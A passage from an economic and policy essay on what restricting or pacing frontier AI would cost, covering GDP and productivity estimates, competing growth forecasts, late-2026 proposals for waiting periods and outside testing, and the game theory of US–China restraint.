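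But GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and American companies import much of their AI equipment, so AI's net contribution to growth was smaller, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen added up software, data centres, power plants and computers, then adjusted for imports. They estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, and without that subtraction the contribution would have been about 1.2 points.

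Estimates for 2025 are much further apart. Gizmodo reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, attributed 92% of growth in the first half of that year to investment in software and information-processing equipment. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year. They measured different periods and categories, and Furman's category includes ordinary office computers. The treatment of imports probably explains much of the remaining difference.

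The value lost by restricting AI depends on what people get from using it, and none of these figures measures that. A country that built data centres and never switched them on would get the same boost to GDP during construction. The builders and the money could also have gone elsewhere. Rainey reports that investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centres squeezed out home building, so a ban on data centres would presumably have left Americans with more houses.

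### What people get from AI now

Revenue is a somewhat better guide, because customers seldom keep paying for something they value at less than its price. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July. That is about 0.3% of American output, although many of their customers are abroad. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, but it still made an operating loss. Revenue can understate a service's value, because customers may value it at many times its price and competition can push revenue down even as the product becomes more useful. But a ban would free the chips and electricity that AI companies use, so the country would not lose all of that revenue.

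Productivity statistics should eventually pick up the benefits that revenue misses, but so far they show little. Experiments consistently find that AI tools help workers with particular tasks, but Soto and colleagues don't see a matching rise in economy-wide productivity. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance, but the trends have been fairly steady, so they may have little to do with AI. One explanation for the missing rise is that a programmer who writes code faster doesn't help a company much if the code then waits weeks for approval. Surveys also suggest that many companies that have adopted AI still use it lightly.

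American labour productivity has recently been growing by about 2.2% a year, up from 1.5%. The acceleration began when AI investment was still small, so AI can't have caused all of it. If AI had, three years at this pace would have left output about 2% higher than it would otherwise have been. But in May, Fortune (2026) reported that total factor productivity, a broader measure of how efficiently the economy uses its workers and equipment, was moving in the opposite direction. In July an economist at the St. Louis Fed told Fortune (2026) that "the aggregate gains will be in the future". New technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread, so he thought a lag of three to five years would be a huge change.

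On this evidence, AI's current value could be anywhere from a few tenths of a percent of American income to about 2%. The standard used for CFCs and reactors counts a loss above 1% as large, so AI in 2026 could be in the grey area or somewhat above it.

Military value is harder to put in these terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, together worth less than 0.1% of its yearly budget. Fogel's question about substitutes is more informative. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Emelia Probasco, 2024) describes an exercise in which an American army corps used Maven, a system that finds targets in images and other data. With about 20 people, the corps worked about as efficiently as a targeting centre that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003, so the substitute for AI in that exercise was about a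 hundred times as many staff.

American forces have since used Maven in a large war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But the number of targets is a poor measure of military value. One strike killed about 120 children at a school, and American officials have blamed outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, among other things. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude during the war, but it predates today's language models, so an army that gave up only frontier AI might keep much of what Maven does.

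### Why growth forecasts differ so much

Because the present value is still modest, premise 4 depends mostly on what people expect. The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem, the rule that a small improvement in one part of the economy matters in proportion to that part's size. The calculation starts from the finding that AI could help with about 20% of work tasks. Acemoglu assumes that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, that it would save 27% of the labour cost, and that labour makes up a little over half of all costs:

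0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.55 ≈ 0.7%

That is the productivity gain over a decade. Acemoglu expects GDP to end up about 1–1.5% higher, including the effect of the extra investment that AI would attract.

These inputs come from early models. The 23% is from a study of computer vision, and the 27% is an average from experiments with the language models of 2022 and 2023. AI has become much cheaper since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If companies found it profitable to use AI for all the exposed tasks, Acemoglu's formula would give 3%. If AI could do half of all tasks and saved half the labour cost, it would give about 14%. Hulten's theorem is unreliable for changes this big, as it was for the oil crises, so the 14% is only a rough guide.

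Acemoglu also leaves out any transformation of science, because it seemed unlikely to affect the whole economy within ten years. That assumption looks less safe now. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

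At the other extreme, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered whether AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times as fast as today. They concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They wrote the paper at Epoch AI, before they founded Mechanize with Barnett.

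Their main argument is that people are the one input to production that investors can't simply buy more of. A company that doubles its machines without doubling its workforce gets less than twice the output. But if machines can do the workers' jobs, then doubling the machines doubles the output, and the economy can reinvest the proceeds and double again. Leaving out further inventions, its growth rate would then be

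share of output reinvested ÷ capital needed per dollar of yearly output − depreciation

Rich economies have roughly $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output. If they reinvested 30% of output and 5% of their capital wore out each year, they would grow by only 5% a year, even with machines doing all the work. To grow by 30% a year at the same reinvestment rate, with 10% of capital wearing out each year, they would have to produce each dollar of output with only $0.75 of capital. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that pay for themselves in about a year, or much faster invention than before. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that physical bottlenecks and regulation might prevent explosive growth.

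The two forecasts differ by a factor of about 200 in yearly growth, and more data on current productivity won't settle which is right. Acemoglu assumes that AI will save part of the cost of some tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume that it will do the worker's whole job. Since both papers appeared, AI has moved towards doing whole jobs. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for its previous model, Claude Opus 5.5. But freelance projects done on a computer are a small and unusually self-contained part of the economy, and nurses and electricians, for example, do very little work of this kind.

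### What three restrictions would remove

Even if AI becomes economically central, the loss from a restriction depends on what it removes. Made-up numbers can show how much the losses differ. Suppose AI is now worth 1% of national income, better models would add 1.5 percentage points a year, and wider use of existing models would add another 0.5. The total of 2 points a year is about fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate and one-fifteenth of explosive growth.

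| Restriction | Loss after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all AI | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| Freeze capability at today's level | 1.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Make each generation take 8 months instead of 6 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Hold every new model back for 6 months, with no effect on the next one | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.75% |

Removing all AI is the most expensive option, and the table probably understates the loss in the first year, because companies that have reorganised their work around AI couldn't immediately hire back the people who used to do it.

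Under a freeze, existing models would still become more useful as companies learned to use them, and they would probably become cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of using a model that scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. But some of that saving came from new models that do the same work with less computation, and a strict freeze would stop developers from making such models.

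If governments had frozen AI in October 2025, agents would still be completing one freelance project in 40 to a professional standard, instead of two in five. People can do the projects that agents would not complete, so the loss would be smaller than it sounds.

The cost of a delay also depends on whether it slows the development of later models. If a developer holds back a finished model for six months but keeps training the next one on schedule, customers are always six months behind. In the example, this costs 0.75% of income every year, and the loss doesn't grow. But if each model helps to build the next, delaying the use of one delays all the later ones. If developers produce three generations of models every two years when they would have produced four, they are two and a half years behind after a decade.

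These results depend heavily on the growth forecast. On Acemoglu's estimate, a six-month delay would cost less than 0.1% of national income, which is marginal. A freeze would cost almost nothing, because the estimate is based on what models could already do in 2023. If AI made the economy grow by 30% a year, the same delay would leave income about 12% lower at any given time than it would have been without the delay.

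The effect of a restriction also depends on the nearest substitute. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that in early December the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. A law that banned only the leading American models would therefore set customers back by about three months of progress, or roughly 0.4% of income in the example, and would do little to limit what AI can do. A worldwide freeze would also stop the substitutes from improving, so it would be more effective and more expensive.

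### The plans to slow down in late 2026

AI developers have begun to ask for limits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to let in independent evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace within hours, "even at a cost". On 29 September the four labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House.

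In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei sets out possible legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from designing better AI systems that nobody understands.

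Anthropic has taken some smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effects of Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use the time to improve the run.

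The waiting periods have more effect because they apply to every new model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland warns that the estimate is very uncertain and generously applies the wait to every small improvement.

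In the worked example, a year of progress is worth 1.5% of income. Anthropic's training delay held up two or three days of progress, worth about 0.01% of income, so it was marginal to society. The legal waiting period would hold up three and a half to five months of progress, worth about 0.4–0.6%, which would put it in the grey area.

Lifland wants far more because he doubts that researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would need an international agreement. Lifland proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If no offer persuaded China to slow down, American developers would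 resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

A slowdown of many years would cost much more than anything Amodei has proposed. If it stopped progress completely for five years, the loss in the example would reach 7.5% of national income. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic would both accept that AI is valuable, but they disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe and whether anyone can make rivals wait.

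Employees have also pressed their companies to go further. VandeHei and Allen report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The heads of OpenAI have called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Suleyman, whose book described the spread of technology as nearly unstoppable, now says "there is no path forward without regulation". But Congress had passed no new law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

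### The objections to pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. He mainly argues that assessments and audits have a fixed cost. If complying cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million. He adds that such rules don't suit the many small, customised models that businesses use.

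This objection is stronger against the audits than against the waiting period, which Amodei would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. Safety advocates also reply that small models can be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. But Sacks is right that a restriction can make a technology less valuable to society and more profitable for the companies that remain. DuPont, similarly, expected to earn more from substitutes than it had from CFCs. So a company that asks for a restriction isn't necessarily offering to make a sacrifice.

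Sacks doesn't object to developers slowing down voluntarily. He would rather make companies pay for the harm their products do than require them to seek approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm, but no company could pay for a global disaster. Sacks thinks the fear of such disasters is exaggerated, and told CBS News in September that it was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

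Chinese critics object instead that American appeals to safety would keep China behind. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and also to deny it advanced chips, and he argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Chinese officials could reasonably take this as a request to accept second place. For China, such an agreement would mean losing both some economic growth and the chance to catch up.

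### Delaying is not forgoing

Amodei supports slowing down but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because rivals would continue. Delay can be very different from abstention, since a company that trains a model in January instead of November still expects to sell it. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else in the plan, but it gives no sign that they expected the delay to cost them much.

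Sceptics can therefore accept everything Anthropic has done so far, because premise 1 is consistent with people giving up things of little value. Amodei says that the company has at times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Stopping would mean giving up something central, but the company would be judging its own product, and the promise has not yet been tested.

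Still, a company in a close race has now chosen to train its next model later than it could have, which is some evidence against Barnett and colleagues' argument that competition makes individual choices nearly irrelevant. Waiting periods also give developers and inspectors practice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this kind of preparation "building the brakes". His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that the case for having the option to slow down is strong even for people who aren't sure it will be needed. A government with that option could decide later, with better evidence, whether to accept a larger loss.

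Carlsmith is less sure about using them. An agreement might concentrate control over AI in too few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. If developers kept finding better methods while a limit was in force, AI might also advance suddenly once governments lifted the limit, before anyone had adapted. Restraint would carry these risks in addition to depriving people of AI's benefits, and the worked example leaves the risks out.

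### Cheap together, expensive alone

A company or country that slows down alone can use its head start for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as the lead lasts. Raschka's comparison suggests that China is three months behind. If so, a 60–90-day waiting period in the United States alone could use up the whole lead, because Lifland expects it to delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The gap may be longer, because American labs have stronger models they haven't released, although Chinese labs may have some too. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might slow down somewhat as well.

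The same delay could therefore be a modest loss for the world and a serious one for the United States. In the worked example, a four-month delay everywhere would cut each country's income by about half a percent. The United States would lose the same income if it alone were delayed, and perhaps its military advantage as well.

Many people infer that each country will race whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith argues that this needn't be true if racing might kill everyone. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence alone faces a 50% chance of extinction. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, and if both hold back it is 10%. Suppose the country values a world that it leads at 1 and extinction at 0, and let *m* be the value of a world that the two countries shape together. If the rival holds back, the country does better by holding back too when

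0.9 × *m* > 0.5 × 1

which is true whenever *m* is above about 0.56. If the rival races, the country does better by racing. Each should therefore do what it expects the other to do, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Nobody has to give up the better outcome for the other's sake, but both have to believe that the other will wait.

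The result depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If a government put the chance of extinction at 5% when it races and 1% when both hold back, it would hold back only if *m* were at least 0.96, meaning that it considered a shared future almost as good as one it led. Carlsmith admits that a government which doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement. A more valuable technology would only give such a government more reason to race.

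An obvious lead in AI can also endanger the country that holds it. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if rivals came to see American AI as a severe enough threat, they might take extreme preventive action, whether or not AI could really shift the balance of power. The United States might reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. This restraint applies to how a country uses AI, so the country could keep building it. However, rivals would find it harder to believe than a limit on building, because a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build a data centre.
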